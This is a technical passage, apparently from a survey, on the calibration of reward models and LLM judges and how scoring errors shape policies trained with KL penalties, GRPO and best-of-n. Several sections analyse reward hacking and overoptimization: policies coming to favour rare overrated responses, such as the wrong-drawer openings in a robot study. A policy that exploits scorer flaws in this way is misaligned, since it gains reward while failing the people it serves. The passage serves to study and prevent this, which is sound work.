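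Statisticians call this hidden error the grouping loss, and *Beyond calibration* (2022) gives a way to estimate a lower bound for it. The Brier score includes this error, so giving the short answers 1.0 and the long ones 0.4 would lower the average Brier score for these 60 answers from 0.21 to 0.12. The mix of short and long answers can change during training, and a frozen scorer's 0.7 would then be wrong even on average.

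### Measured calibration of reward models and judges

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) made an early measurement of calibration in language-model reward models. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they trained preference models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They grouped test pairs by the difference between the two scores, Δ, and plotted how often people had preferred the higher-scoring response. If a model is calibrated on pairs, the points lie on the curve σ(Δ).

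Models trained and tested only on comparisons of helpfulness followed the curve closely. Models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident: people preferred the higher-scoring response somewhat more often than the scores implied. Bai and colleagues concluded that a policy's gain in score should produce a predictable gain in human preference, as long as the scores stay in the range they tested and the responses resemble the training data. They also found that accuracy fell when both responses in a pair scored highly. Some of that drop is expected, since two high-scoring responses usually have similar scores and are hard to tell apart.

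More recent reward models have also done well on pairs. *RewardUQ* trained models on a public preference dataset and tested two sizes, 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs. The ECE was below 0.1 with every method, though the smaller models were slightly overconfident in their firm predictions. The researchers had first discarded training settings with an ECE above 0.05 on validation data, so these figures come from models selected partly for calibration.

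Without such training, calibration can be much worse. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) compared a general 32-billion-parameter model with two reward models of the same size, also on RewardBench:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| General model | 69.6% | 0.267 |
| Trained to predict a distribution over quality ratings | 81.0% | 0.106 |
| The same, with a further method that uses quality labels | 90.9% | 0.052 |

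Calibration and accuracy improved together here, but they don't always. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that the classifiers of its day were more accurate than earlier ones but worse calibrated. Among current reward models, Thies and colleagues found a strong but imperfect correlation between ECE and accuracy on RewardBench 2, where the model picks the best of four responses. The correlation was weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. They suggest that a small slip in these tasks can make a response entirely wrong, so the model's confidence is a poorer guide to correctness.

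A reward model can rank responses poorly and still be calibrated. In *It Takes Two*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024) asked people to compare responses from two policies to 1,000 prompts. The reward model did well on standard preference benchmarks but disagreed with people on about 40% of these pairs. Because it agreed with them on about 60%, it would have been calibrated on these pairs if it had given each of its choices a 60% chance of being preferred, and badly overconfident if it had given each a 90% chance.

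Language-model judges tend to be overconfident. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) documented this in a test of 14 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, using ECE, the Brier score and three other measures.

For single responses, the clearest case is the 2025 Skywork reward model mentioned earlier, whose σ(r) averaged 0.90 when 47% of answers were right. Agnihotri and Kapoor measured its ECE on PPE as 0.455, most of which came from the 0.43 gap between these two figures. A correction fitted on 100 labelled answers reduced the ECE to 0.073 but left the AUROC at only 0.71, because this kind of correction doesn't change the ranking. With the same number of labels, the model's ECE on the pairs in RM-Bench was 0.022.

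### Problems often mistaken for miscalibration

Noisy labels can make a good scorer look bad. If seven out of ten people prefer y₂, the right prediction is 70%, even though three out of ten labels will favor the other response. Even a scorer that predicts 70% will average a Brier score of 0.21 on such pairs, and no scorer can average lower. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains judges to predict the whole distribution of preferences, whereas other methods train on a single preferred answer.

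Mistaken labels, as distinct from honest disagreement, can make a calibrated scorer look overconfident. Suppose a scorer gives 0.95 to answers that are right 95% of the time, but the answer key is wrong about one answer in ten. Then 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86% of these answers will be marked right, and the scorer will appear overconfident by nine points. A correction fitted to that key would make its scores worse. Carefully relabelling a small sample can show whether the scorer or the key is at fault. When Bai and colleagues compared labels on about 320 pairs, their largest preference model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, so some of the model's apparent errors were probably errors or differences of opinion in the labels, though they suspected that the sample was not representative.

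A scorer can also be calibrated for the wrong quality. Bai and colleagues tested their models on pairs written to check for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and found three on which the largest model was confidently wrong. In each, one response admitted not knowing the answer and the other was fluent but misleading. The worst case was a question about US presidential elections, where the model strongly preferred an explanation that gave the wrong number of electors. If crowdworkers would have preferred it too, the model predicted their choice correctly, and the designer would need labels for accuracy rather than more of the crowdworkers' labels. Bai and colleagues suggest that the model may instead have erred because it had trained only on text from language models, and people had written the misleading response.

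The word "calibration" also describes how well a language model states its own certainty, and Thies and colleagues point out that the literature on human feedback uses it in both senses. If a policy writes "I am 95% sure" in 100 answers and 30 of them are right, the policy is overconfident, but a scorer that gives those answers 0.3 is calibrated. A scorer that favors confident wording can train a policy to overstate its certainty, but the calibration of each still has to be measured separately.

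## Which scoring errors change the trained policy

A scoring error harms training only if it changes the policy that training produces. Some small errors can change the policy a great deal, even though some large ones have no effect. For the objective with a KL penalty, a formula for the best policy shows which errors matter.

### The best policy for a given scorer

The policy that maximizes expected score minus the KL penalty is

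π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all responses to prompt x add up to 1. This is a standard result, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues build their analysis on it. To check it, solve the formula for r and substitute the result into the objective. For one prompt, the objective becomes

λ log Z(x) − λ × KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the only optimal policy.

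For two responses to the same prompt, Z(x) cancels:

π\*(y₁|x) / π\*(y₂|x) = [π₀(y₁|x) / π₀(y₂|x)] × exp((r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))/λ)

A score lead of 0.2 multiplies the odds of y₁ over y₂ by e² (about 7) when λ = 0.1, and by e²⁰ (about 485 million) when λ = 0.01.

The formula multiplies the reference policy's probabilities, so training can't produce a response whose probability under the reference policy is zero, as *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) notes. But language models give nearly every response some probability. Suppose the reference policy writes some response once in a million attempts, and its score is 0.2 higher than all the others. With λ = 0.1, the best policy writes it about 7 times in a million. With λ = 0.01, it makes up 99.8% of the best policy's output.

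Real runs usually stop before reaching this optimum. Agnihotri and Kapoor used a λ of 0.001, at which a lead of 0.02 produces a factor of 485 million, but they trained for only 100 steps. For such runs, the formula shows which way training pushes the policy rather than where it ends up.

The table applies the formula to one prompt with three possible responses, A, B and C, and λ = 0.2. Their true rewards are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The numbers are invented.

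| Scores for A, B and C | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 30% | 50% | 0.54 |
| Correct: 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 | 53% | 29% | 18% | 0.67 |
| All raised by 0.1: 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 | 53% | 29% | 18% | 0.67 |
| All doubled: 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 | 80% | 16% | 4% | 0.75 |
| B too high, same order: 0.8, 0.75, 0.4 | 40% | 47% | 13% | 0.65 |
| C too high: 0.8, 0.6, 1.0 | 12% | 7% | 81% | 0.46 |

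### Shifts and changes of scale

Adding a constant C(x) to every score for a prompt does not change which policy is best. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* by subtracting a separate reference value from each prompt's scores. This subtraction alone did not change how well the trained policy performed.

Multiplying every score by a has the same effect as dividing λ by a, since exp(ar/λ) = exp(r/(λ/a)). A uniformly overconfident scalar reward model scales its scores in this way. Suppose people prefer the better response in 73% of pairs, which corresponds to a gap of one point, but the model gives those pairs a gap of two points and so predicts 88%. If all its gaps are twice as large as they should be, training behaves as if the KL penalty were half as strong, and doubling λ fixes this exactly. Developers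 often choose λ by trying several values, so they may correct for the overconfidence without knowing about it.

In the table, doubling the scores raises the true reward because the scorer ranks the responses correctly and a weaker penalty lets the policy move further toward A. If the scorer also made other mistakes, the weaker penalty would magnify their effect on the policy too.

When a judge outputs probabilities, overconfidence pushes its scores toward 0 and 1, which widens some gaps between scores and narrows others. For example, if it doubles the log-odds, scores of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.95 become 0.69, 0.94 and 0.997. The first gap grows from 0.20 to 0.25 while the second shrinks from 0.15 to 0.06, so no single change in λ can undo the distortion.

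The scale of a reward model's scores matters less without a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues rescaled their reward models' scores after their experiments and noted that this does not affect best-of-n and probably would not have affected their reinforcement learning. They used Adam, an optimizer that adapts its step size to the size of the gradients, so multiplying all the scores by ten leaves the steps nearly the same. Nearly all their runs also had no KL penalty (λ = 0). With a positive λ, rescaling changes the weight of the scores relative to the penalty.

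The scale can also differ from prompt to prompt. Suppose the reference policy answers each of two questions correctly half the time, and λ is 0.1. The scorer puts right answers 0.3 above wrong ones on the first question and 0.1 above on the second. The best policy answers the first correctly 95% of the time and the second 73% of the time. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.50 on the first and 0.11 on the second. If the true rewards differ by the same amount on both questions, no single λ is right for both. Developers commonly monitor the average KL divergence, which would not show this difference between questions.

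### Distortions that keep the order

A scoring error can widen some gaps between scores and narrow others without changing how the responses rank. Best-of-n then picks the same response as before, but the trained policy changes. In the table, A still has the highest score after B's score rises from 0.6 to 0.75, but B becomes the trained policy's most common response because the reference policy already produced it more often than A.

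Wang and colleagues give an example of two very good responses, one that people would prefer to a reference response 99% of the time and another that they would prefer 99.9% of the time. On the Bradley–Terry scale, they are 2.3 points apart, so with λ = 1 training multiplies the odds of the slightly better one over the other by 10. If the score is instead the logarithm of the probability of beating the reference response, the factor is 1.01. Both scales rank the two responses in the same order. A learned reward model probably can't distinguish 99% from 99.9% reliably, so much of the factor of 10 may come from noise.

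They then trained policies on both kinds of score, using PPO and a small version of Google's PaLM 2. At every KL divergence they tried, the policy trained on the logarithmic scores won more comparisons, according to two separate evaluator models. It also relied less on habits that the reward models overrated, such as formatting answers as lists.

The logarithmic scale works only if each prompt has a sensible reference value. Using zero for every prompt led to worse performance than using the original scores. With zero as the reference, the free constant C(x), which was harmless in the original scores, shifts each prompt's scores along the curve and so changes how much the curve compresses them.

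The distortion can also come from the training objective. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies an objective that rewards a policy for the best of k responses rather than the average. With a KL penalty, this objective has the same optimal policy as the ordinary objective with transformed scores. The transformation preserves the order of the scores but multiplies a small gap at score r by k × F(r)^(k−1), where F(r) is the share of the optimal policy's responses that score no higher than r. With k = 4, gaps near the top become up to four times larger and gaps near the bottom almost vanish. The logarithmic scale, by contrast, compresses gaps at the top.

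One remedy is to discard the original scale. *InfAlign* (2024) replaces each score with a value between 0 and 1, chosen so that the reference policy's responses to each prompt are spread evenly over that range. Any distortion that preserves the order of the scores then has no effect, because it leaves the new values unchanged. The method also discards real information about how much responses differ in quality, because a prompt whose responses are almost equally good gets the same spread as one whose responses differ greatly. *InfAlign* calls the procedure reward calibration, but the resulting values are not probabilities of success.

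### Errors that depend on the response

In the last row of the table, the scorer overrates C by 0.6 and scores A and B correctly. Training raises C's share from 50% to 81% and lowers the average true reward from 0.54 to 0.46.

To see the effect of such errors in general, let r\* be the true reward and e(x, y) = r(x, y) − r\*(x, y) the scorer's error. Then

policy trained on the scorer ∝ policy trained on the true reward × exp(e(x, y)/λ)

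where ∝ means "proportional to". An error shared by all responses to a prompt cancels when we rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. An error on only some of them favors or penalizes those responses. For C, the factor is exp(0.6/0.2), or about 20.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues show how such an error can arise without affecting the reward model's training loss. Suppose a dataset contains some answers with written-out reasoning and some direct answers, and labelers compare only answers of the same type. A reward model can then add M to every score of one type and subtract M from every score of the other, and still predict every label just as well. But the policy can write either type for the same prompt, so with M = 0.1 and λ = 0.1, the odds of the favored type rise by a factor of 7, whether or not its answers are better. Calibration tests on pairs from the same dataset would not detect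 the error either, so developers would need comparisons between the two types.

### The same errors under GRPO

GRPO changes the policy through advantages, so we can sort scoring errors by how they affect those advantages. Suppose one of eight responses is correct. A perfect scorer gives it 1 and the others 0, while a cautious scorer gives it 0.7 and the others 0.4.

| Scores | Advantage of the right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
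|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.875 | −0.125 |
| 0.7 and 0.4 | 0.26 | −0.04 |
| Either pair, after dividing by the group's standard deviation | 2.65 | −0.38 |

The cautious scorer is badly calibrated. If every group looked like this one, its ECE would be 1/8 × 0.3 + 7/8 × 0.4 = 0.39. But when GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the cautious scorer produces the same advantages as the perfect scorer, apart from the effect of the tiny constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero. Without the division, the advantages are 30% as large. If they are smaller on every prompt, a higher learning rate can compensate, but if they are smaller only on chemistry questions, those questions influence the policy less than the others.

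If the cautious scorer also gives one wrong answer a score of 0.9, the group's mean rises to 0.5. The right answer then gets an advantage of 0.2, the overrated answer gets 0.4, and the other six get −0.1. The update weights the overrated answer twice as heavily as the right one, and dividing by the standard deviation does not change that ratio. Gupta and Joshi explain that random flips of 0-or-1 rewards, by contrast, mostly shrink the average advantage.

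If the scorer uses only two values, a distortion that keeps their order is harmless after division, because it only shifts and rescales the scores. With more than two values, such a distortion can reverse an update. For example, four responses with scores of 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 have a mean of 0.5, so training makes the response with 0.6 more likely. If the scorer gives that response 0.3 instead, it still ranks second, but the mean is now 0.425, so training makes it less likely.

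| Error | Optimum with a KL penalty | GRPO without division | GRPO with division | Best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant added per prompt | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| All scores multiplied by a | Like dividing λ by a | Updates a times larger before the optimizer adapts | No change | No change |
| Scale differs by prompt | More drift on some prompts | Some prompts count more | No change | No change |
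| Uneven distortion that keeps the order | Changes | Changes | Changes, unless there are only two score values | No change |
| Error on particular responses | Changes | Changes | Changes | Changes if the top response changes |

### Accurate scorers that teach slowly

A scorer can rank every response correctly and still train a policy slowly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trace this to low reward variance, meaning that the policy's own responses to a prompt get similar scores. If the responses that the policy is likely to write all score nearly the same, the gradient of the training objective is small, and they prove that it can't grow quickly as training continues. The time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this lower bound.

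Their experiments used Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, and a separate reward model as the source of true rewards. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and other models' responses. They made a sixth scorer by squeezing the true reward's scores together without changing their order. They then put all the scorers on a common scale. The table shows four of the six, along with the true reward.

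| Scorer | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained only on other responses | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed scorer improved the policy's true reward much more slowly than the less accurate scorers. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on some learned reward models worked better than training directly on the true reward. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses, though the second figure depends heavily on the squeezed scorer. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of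 0.94.

High variance does not help if the scores are wrong. When Razin and colleagues tested four public reward models, the least accurate had the highest variance and produced the largest increase in its own score, but not the largest increase in true reward. In longer runs, learned reward models stopped improving true reward sooner and sometimes began to reduce it.

Multiplying closely spaced scores by a constant raises their variance but does not solve the problem. Training estimates the gradient from a limited number of samples, so if the useful part of the gradient is small, multiplication amplifies the noise along with it. In preliminary tests, rescaling left the pattern unchanged. For best-of-n, however, a scorer that ranks every response correctly is optimal no matter how close together its scores are.

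The effect of a scoring error also depends on how often the policy writes the response and how the response's score compares with the average. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyze this for a simplified policy with one prompt, exact gradients and no KL penalty. If the average score is 0.5, training usually makes a bad response less likely whether it gets the correct score of 0.1 or a mistaken 0.3. Errors on responses that the policy almost never writes also have little effect over a fixed amount of training, although the formula for the optimum shows that they can eventually matter if the KL penalty is weak.

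Some scoring errors even help. In one of their simulations, the best response has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all the rest have −1. If the policy starts out producing the best response 0.1% of the time and the mediocre one 10% of the time, the mediocre one initially gets about 90 times the push, because each response's push is its probability times its advantage. The policy then settles on the mediocre response and can stay there for a very long time. A scorer that wrongly gives the mediocre response −1 avoids this delay.

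Shang and colleagues found a similar effect in a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, which had to satisfy two constraints in each response. When one constraint was much easier than the other, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding it only for satisfying both taught it both. In other cases half credit worked and the stricter reward failed. They also devised a version of ranking accuracy that ignores mistakes unlikely to do harm. It usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 in their main experiments.

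### How large the loss can become

Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive an exact expression for the true reward lost by training on a faulty scorer. The scorer's error, e(x, y), enters the expression through exp(e(x, y)/λ), so the loss can grow exponentially with the error and with 1/λ.

For example, a reference policy might write a good response 99% of the time and a bad one 1% of the time. Their true rewards are 0.5 and 0. The scorer rates the good response correctly but overrates the bad one.

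| Score of the bad response | Root-mean-square error under the reference policy | Bad responses after training, λ = 0.1 | Bad responses after training, λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.06 | 3% | 7% |
| 0.7 | 0.07 | 7% | 36% |
| 0.8 | 0.08 | 17% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 36% | 97% |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 60% | 99.6% |

With λ = 0.1, the first two 0.1 increases in the bad response's score each make bad responses about two and a half times as common. The growth then slows because the share can't exceed 100%. Over the same rows, the root-mean-square error, a common measure of scorer accuracy, rises only from 0.06 to 0.10 because the reference policy rarely writes the bad response.

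Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove an upper limit, which they use in their theorem on ensembles:

loss in true reward ≤ C × (standard deviation of the true reward) × (root-mean-square error)

where C is at most exp(2B/λ)/λ and B is the largest absolute value that either the scores or the true rewards can take. The limit applies to one prompt at a time and requires bounded rewards. It also assumes that training reaches the exact optimum of the KL-penalized objective, both with the scorer and with the true reward. Both the standard deviation and the error are measured on the reference policy's responses.

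A small enough error therefore guarantees a small loss, but how small the error must be depends heavily on λ. With B = 1, C is at most 7.4 for λ = 1 and about 5 billion for λ = 0.1. The true reward can't fall by more than its own range, so at λ = 0.1 the limit is almost useless unless the scorer is nearly perfect.

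## Why a scorer calibrated before training can be wrong during it

A common argument holds that testing a frozen scorer before training says little about how accurate its scores will be during training. The argument has four premises:

1. A calibration test describes one distribution of responses.
2. Training changes that distribution.
3. The change favors responses with high scores.
4. High-scoring responses include more than their share of overrated ones.

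If all four conditions are true, the average score during training will exceed the true reward, even if the two matched beforehand. The first three hold in almost any run. The fourth, that high-scoring responses are overrated, depends on how thoroughly the scorer is calibrated, and in one case training does no harm.

### Tested on some responses, used on others

Rare responses have little effect on ECE, as shown earlier, or on the loss that a reward model is trained to minimize. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) consider a reward model too simple to match the true reward everywhere. It fits best where its training responses are most common. Even with unlimited training data from the initial policy, it is generally not the best available model for the responses that the policy generates later.

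In one illustrative task, the policy picked a point in a square. The true reward had many peaks and dips, and the reward model was a network with only four hidden units. At first the reward model ranked the policy's points accurately. As the policy moved, the ranking got worse, and the true reward rose and then fell.

A language model's responses also change during training. In the main experiment by Agnihotri and Kapoor, the average length of the policy's solutions to test problems grew from 837 to 1,056 tokens in 100 steps. A policy trained on the answer key reached 1,049 tokens, so the extra length was probably not a way of exploiting the judge. The judge stayed fairly well calibrated throughout the main experiment, so a change in the responses doesn't always make a scorer wrong.

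That training favors high scores follows from its objective. For the best policy under a KL penalty, Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the gain in expected score is exactly

λ × [KL(π\* ‖ π₀) + KL(π₀ ‖ π\*)]

This is positive unless the policy hasn't changed.

### When calibration survives training

In the formula for the best policy, training multiplies the probability of each response by exp(r(x, y)/λ)/Z(x). For a given prompt, this factor depends only on the score. Suppose that responses scored 0.8 make up 10% of the policy's answers to a prompt, and that 80% of them are right. If training raises their share to 60%, the right ones and the wrong ones both become six times as common, so 80% are still right. In general,

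P(good | x, score = s) under π\* = P(good | x, score = s) under π₀

If the right side equals s for every score and every prompt, so does the left side, and the scorer stays calibrated at any λ. Its mean score then equals the policy's accuracy, so accuracy rises whenever the mean score does and overoptimization can't occur. For example, if 60% of the answers to a prompt score 0.8 and 40% score 0.2, accuracy starts at 56% and rises toward 80% as λ falls.

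High-scoring responses are not overrated in this case, so the fourth premise fails.

Best-of-n selection has the same property if it breaks ties at random, because a response's chance of selection then depends only on its own score and its competitors' scores. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) gives a more general theorem, not specific to reward models. A predictor is multicalibrated if it is calibrated under many weightings of the data at once. Such a predictor stays calibrated on a new distribution if the ratio of new to old probabilities is close to one of those weightings.

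The result holds only if the scorer is calibrated at every score level, separately for each prompt, and the policy follows the formula. ECE doesn't test for either calibration condition, and real training doesn't guarantee that the policy follows the formula.

### Rare responses with very high scores

Suppose a policy gives three types of response to a prompt. 60% score 0.8 and are right 80% of the time, 39% score 0.2 and are right 20% of the time, and the remaining 1% score 0.99 and are always wrong. The scorer is perfectly calibrated on the first two types, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is only 0.01. A developer who labels 100 random responses has a 37% chance of seeing none of the always-wrong type.

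The table shows the best policy for several values of λ.

| λ | Scored 0.8 | Scored 0.2 | Scored 0.99 | Mean score | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0.57 | 56% | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 93% | 3% | 4% | 0.79 | 75% | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.1% | 10% | 0.82 | 72% | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 57% | 0% | 43% | 0.88 | 46% | 0.42 |
| 0.02 | 0.4% | 0% | 99.6% | 0.99 | 0.4% | 0.99 |

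Training mostly replaces poor responses with good ones when the penalty is strong, but it replaces the good ones with the bad type when the penalty is weak. A response overtakes one that was k times as common when its score is higher by more than λ log k. Here k is 60 and the score difference is 0.19, so the bad type becomes the most common once λ falls below about 0.046. The mean score rises with each row of the table.

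At λ = 0.2, accuracy has risen by 19 points, but the bad type is already four times as common as before. A developer who watched only accuracy would see no problem. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in a simulated robot told to open the middle drawer. Training against a frozen reward model raised successes by 10.2 percentage points and openings of the wrong drawer by 10.9.

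On the initial policy's attempts, the reward model separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.85. But most of those failures were attempts that got nowhere, which are easy to recognize. For separating successes from wrong-drawer openings, the AUROC was 0.54, barely better than chance.

The formula for the best policy explains why both outcomes grew. Under weak optimization, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is higher than that of the attempts it can replace. Luo and colleagues used this rule to predict, before training, which of three block arrangements would lead the robot to stack the wrong block. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not increase in the other two.

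Errors at the top of the scale also do more damage than errors at the bottom. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for the case where the reference policy's true rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the scorer assigns the same values in the wrong order. At λ = 0.1, a correct scorer yields an average true reward of 0.90. A scorer that reverses the order of the worse half still yields 0.90, but one that reverses the order of the better half yields 0.60. As the penalty weakens, the average with the better half reversed rises from 0.50 to about 0.63 near λ = 0.2, then falls back toward 0.50.

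### Calibration that holds only on average across prompts

A scorer can have an ECE of exactly zero and still lead training to reduce accuracy. Suppose that 40% of the prompts are easy and 60% are hard, and that 100 responses divide as follows:

| Prompts | Score | Responses | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.8 | 40 | 40 |
| Hard | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| Hard | 0.2 | 50 | 10 |

Of the 50 responses scored 0.8, 40 are right, and of the 50 scored 0.2, 10 are right, so the scorer is calibrated at both levels. But training at λ = 0.1 raises the share of answers to hard prompts that score 0.8 from 17% to 99%, and all of those high-scoring answers are wrong. The mean score rises from 0.50 to 0.80, while accuracy falls from 50% to 40%.

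The calibration at 0.8 depended on the mix of easy and hard prompts among responses with that score. Before training, four out of five of these responses came from easy prompts. Training raises the share of high scores within each prompt but doesn't change how often each prompt comes up, so afterwards most responses scored 0.8 come from hard prompts.

Agnihotri and Kapoor saw a related failure when they trained a policy only on 1,758 problems that it usually failed. Their judge gave the policy's answers an average score of 0.28, although only 17% were right. The same judge had been slightly too cautious on the full set of problems. They had fitted its probabilities to answers to problems of mixed difficulty, and this calibration did not hold on the hard problems. The choice of problems rather than the policy's learning caused this shift, but in both cases calibration on a mixture did not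 make the scores accurate for one part of it.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) studies the same problem outside language models. The paper simulates refugee placement in cities, in a setting where no placement method can do better than random assignment. The standard method trains a model on past placements, chooses new placements that the model rates highly, and uses a model to estimate the benefit. In the simulation, this estimate was a gain in employment of about 60%. The paper also proves that false gains can be arbitrarily large even when the model is accurate, stable and well calibrated on past data. A model that is right on average about past placements can still be wrong about the particular ones that the optimizer selects.

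### Changes within a score level

Even a scorer calibrated for each prompt can fail if the policy doesn't follow the formula. Suppose that 12.5% of the answers to a prompt score 0.8. One wrong stock answer makes up 2.5%, and 1,000 differently worded right answers, each with a probability of 0.01%, make up the other 10%. The score is calibrated because 80% of these answers are right.

The formula would multiply the probability of every response scored 0.8 by the same factor. But in a simple policy that stores a separate adjustable number for each response, the push on each number is the response's probability times its advantage. The stock answer therefore gets 250 times as strong a push as any single right answer. As its probability grows faster than theirs, the share of right answers among responses scored 0.8 falls.

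A language model uses the same weights to produce all its responses, so reinforcing one right answer also makes similar ones more likely. This could shift the mix of responses in either direction, depending on which ones are easier for the model to learn. The score contains no information about that.

There is indirect evidence that real training departs from the formula. In tests by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, PPO and GRPO fell well short of the best possible score, so some of the change in these policies was not what the formula prescribes. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. They point out that a policy can change in ways that affect neither the score nor the true reward. Neither result shows how often the mix of good and bad responses at a given score changes.

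*SWE-RM* (2025), a paper on reward models for software agents, argues that a calibrated score gives unbiased training updates. This is true only if right and wrong answers with the same score would change the policy's weights in the same way. Otherwise, the updates differ on average from those based on an answer key, which would reward the right answers scored 0.8 more than the wrong ones, while the scorer rewards them all equally.

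### Why independent noise disappoints but causes no decline

High-scoring responses are overrated on average if each score is the true reward plus random noise. Let the true reward have mean μ and variance σ², and let the noise have mean 0 and variance τ². If both follow normal distributions and are independent, the expected true reward of a response with score s is

μ + (s − μ) × σ²/(σ² + τ²)

Gao and colleagues use this formula to analyze overoptimization. With μ = 0 and σ = τ = 1, the fraction is one half, so a response that scores 3 has an expected true reward of 1.5. High-scoring responses tend to be good, but they also tend to have noise that raised their scores.

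The table applies the formula to best-of-n.

| Responses to choose from | Average score of the winner | Average true reward of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

The gap between the two columns grows, so a developer who expects the true reward to match the score will overestimate it by more and more. But the true reward never falls as the score rises, because the fraction σ²/(σ² + τ²) is positive and the same at every score. Halving all the scores would calibrate this scorer without changing which response scores highest.

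Independent noise does even less harm under a KL penalty. Training multiplies the probability of a response with true reward q and noise z by exp(q/λ) × exp(z/λ), apart from the constant Z(x). If the noise is independent of q, the second factor has the same average at every level of true reward and cancels. The policy then reaches the same average true reward as one trained on the true reward with the same λ, although it moves further from the reference policy. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) covers the general case, in which the average of the second factor depends on how the error varies among responses of the same true quality. If the error varies more at some levels of quality than at others, the second factor no longer cancels.

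The calculation also requires the average of exp(z/λ) to be finite. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values are common enough to make this average infinite. Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t². A policy that writes a response scoring 1,000 once in every 1,000 attempts raises its average score by about 1, but its KL divergence from the reference policy is about 0.006. The other 999 responses are no better than before. With even rarer and higher scores, a policy can reach any average score with almost no KL divergence and no gain in true reward.

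Kwa and colleagues tested two public reward models of the time and found scores consistent with light tails, where extreme values are very rare. A judge that outputs probabilities can't produce heavy-tailed scores, since they stay between 0 and 1. Kwa and colleagues also warn that real errors are probably not independent of quality. In the three-type example above, the largest errors belong to one kind of bad response, and accuracy collapses even though all the scores are below 1.

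Gao and colleagues saw the true reward fall in their experiments, so they concluded that independent noise alone could not explain the results. They expected the main cause to be responses unlike the reward model's training data. For instance, a reward model trained on short answers might learn that longer answers are better, and keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

### Low test error does not guarantee a good policy

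Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, prove that testing a reward model on a fixed set of data can guarantee little about the policy trained with it. They measure harm by regret, the true reward a policy loses compared with the best possible policy, scaled so that 1 is the worst. They call a data distribution safe if, for every reward model with an average error below ε on that data, a policy that is optimal under that model has regret below L.

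Any distribution that gives every possible response some probability is safe if the scorer's error, ε, is small enough. But the rarer the rarest response is, the smaller ε must be. A language model can write so many different responses that some must be extremely rare, which puts the required accuracy out of reach.

For fixed ε and L, a data distribution is unsafe whenever some policy has regret of at least L and its responses are rare enough in the data. A reward model can match the true reward everywhere except on those responses, and score them so highly that the bad policy ranks best, while its average error stays below ε. In a summary of the work, Lukas Fluri gives the example of harmful answers in which a cat emoji replaces every space. A reward model could rate these answers highly without noticeably increasing its test error, because almost none of them appear in the data.

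Regularization, such as a KL penalty, doesn't remove the problem. Fluri and colleagues prove this for reward models trained on comparisons between the reference policy's own responses. Their result applies when, for every prompt, the reference policy gives a sufficiently low probability to at least one response with a low true reward. A reward model can then predict people's choices in the data almost perfectly and still produce a policy with high regret, even if training reaches the exact optimum of the KL-penalized objective.

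As the earlier one-in-a-million example showed, the penalty holds back a rare response only if λ is large enough compared with the response's lead in score. A response that rare needs a lead of about 13.8λ to make up half of the trained policy's output, assuming all other responses score the same. At λ = 0.1, the lead is about 1.4 points, which is impossible for a judge that scores from 0 to 1 but possible for a scalar reward model.

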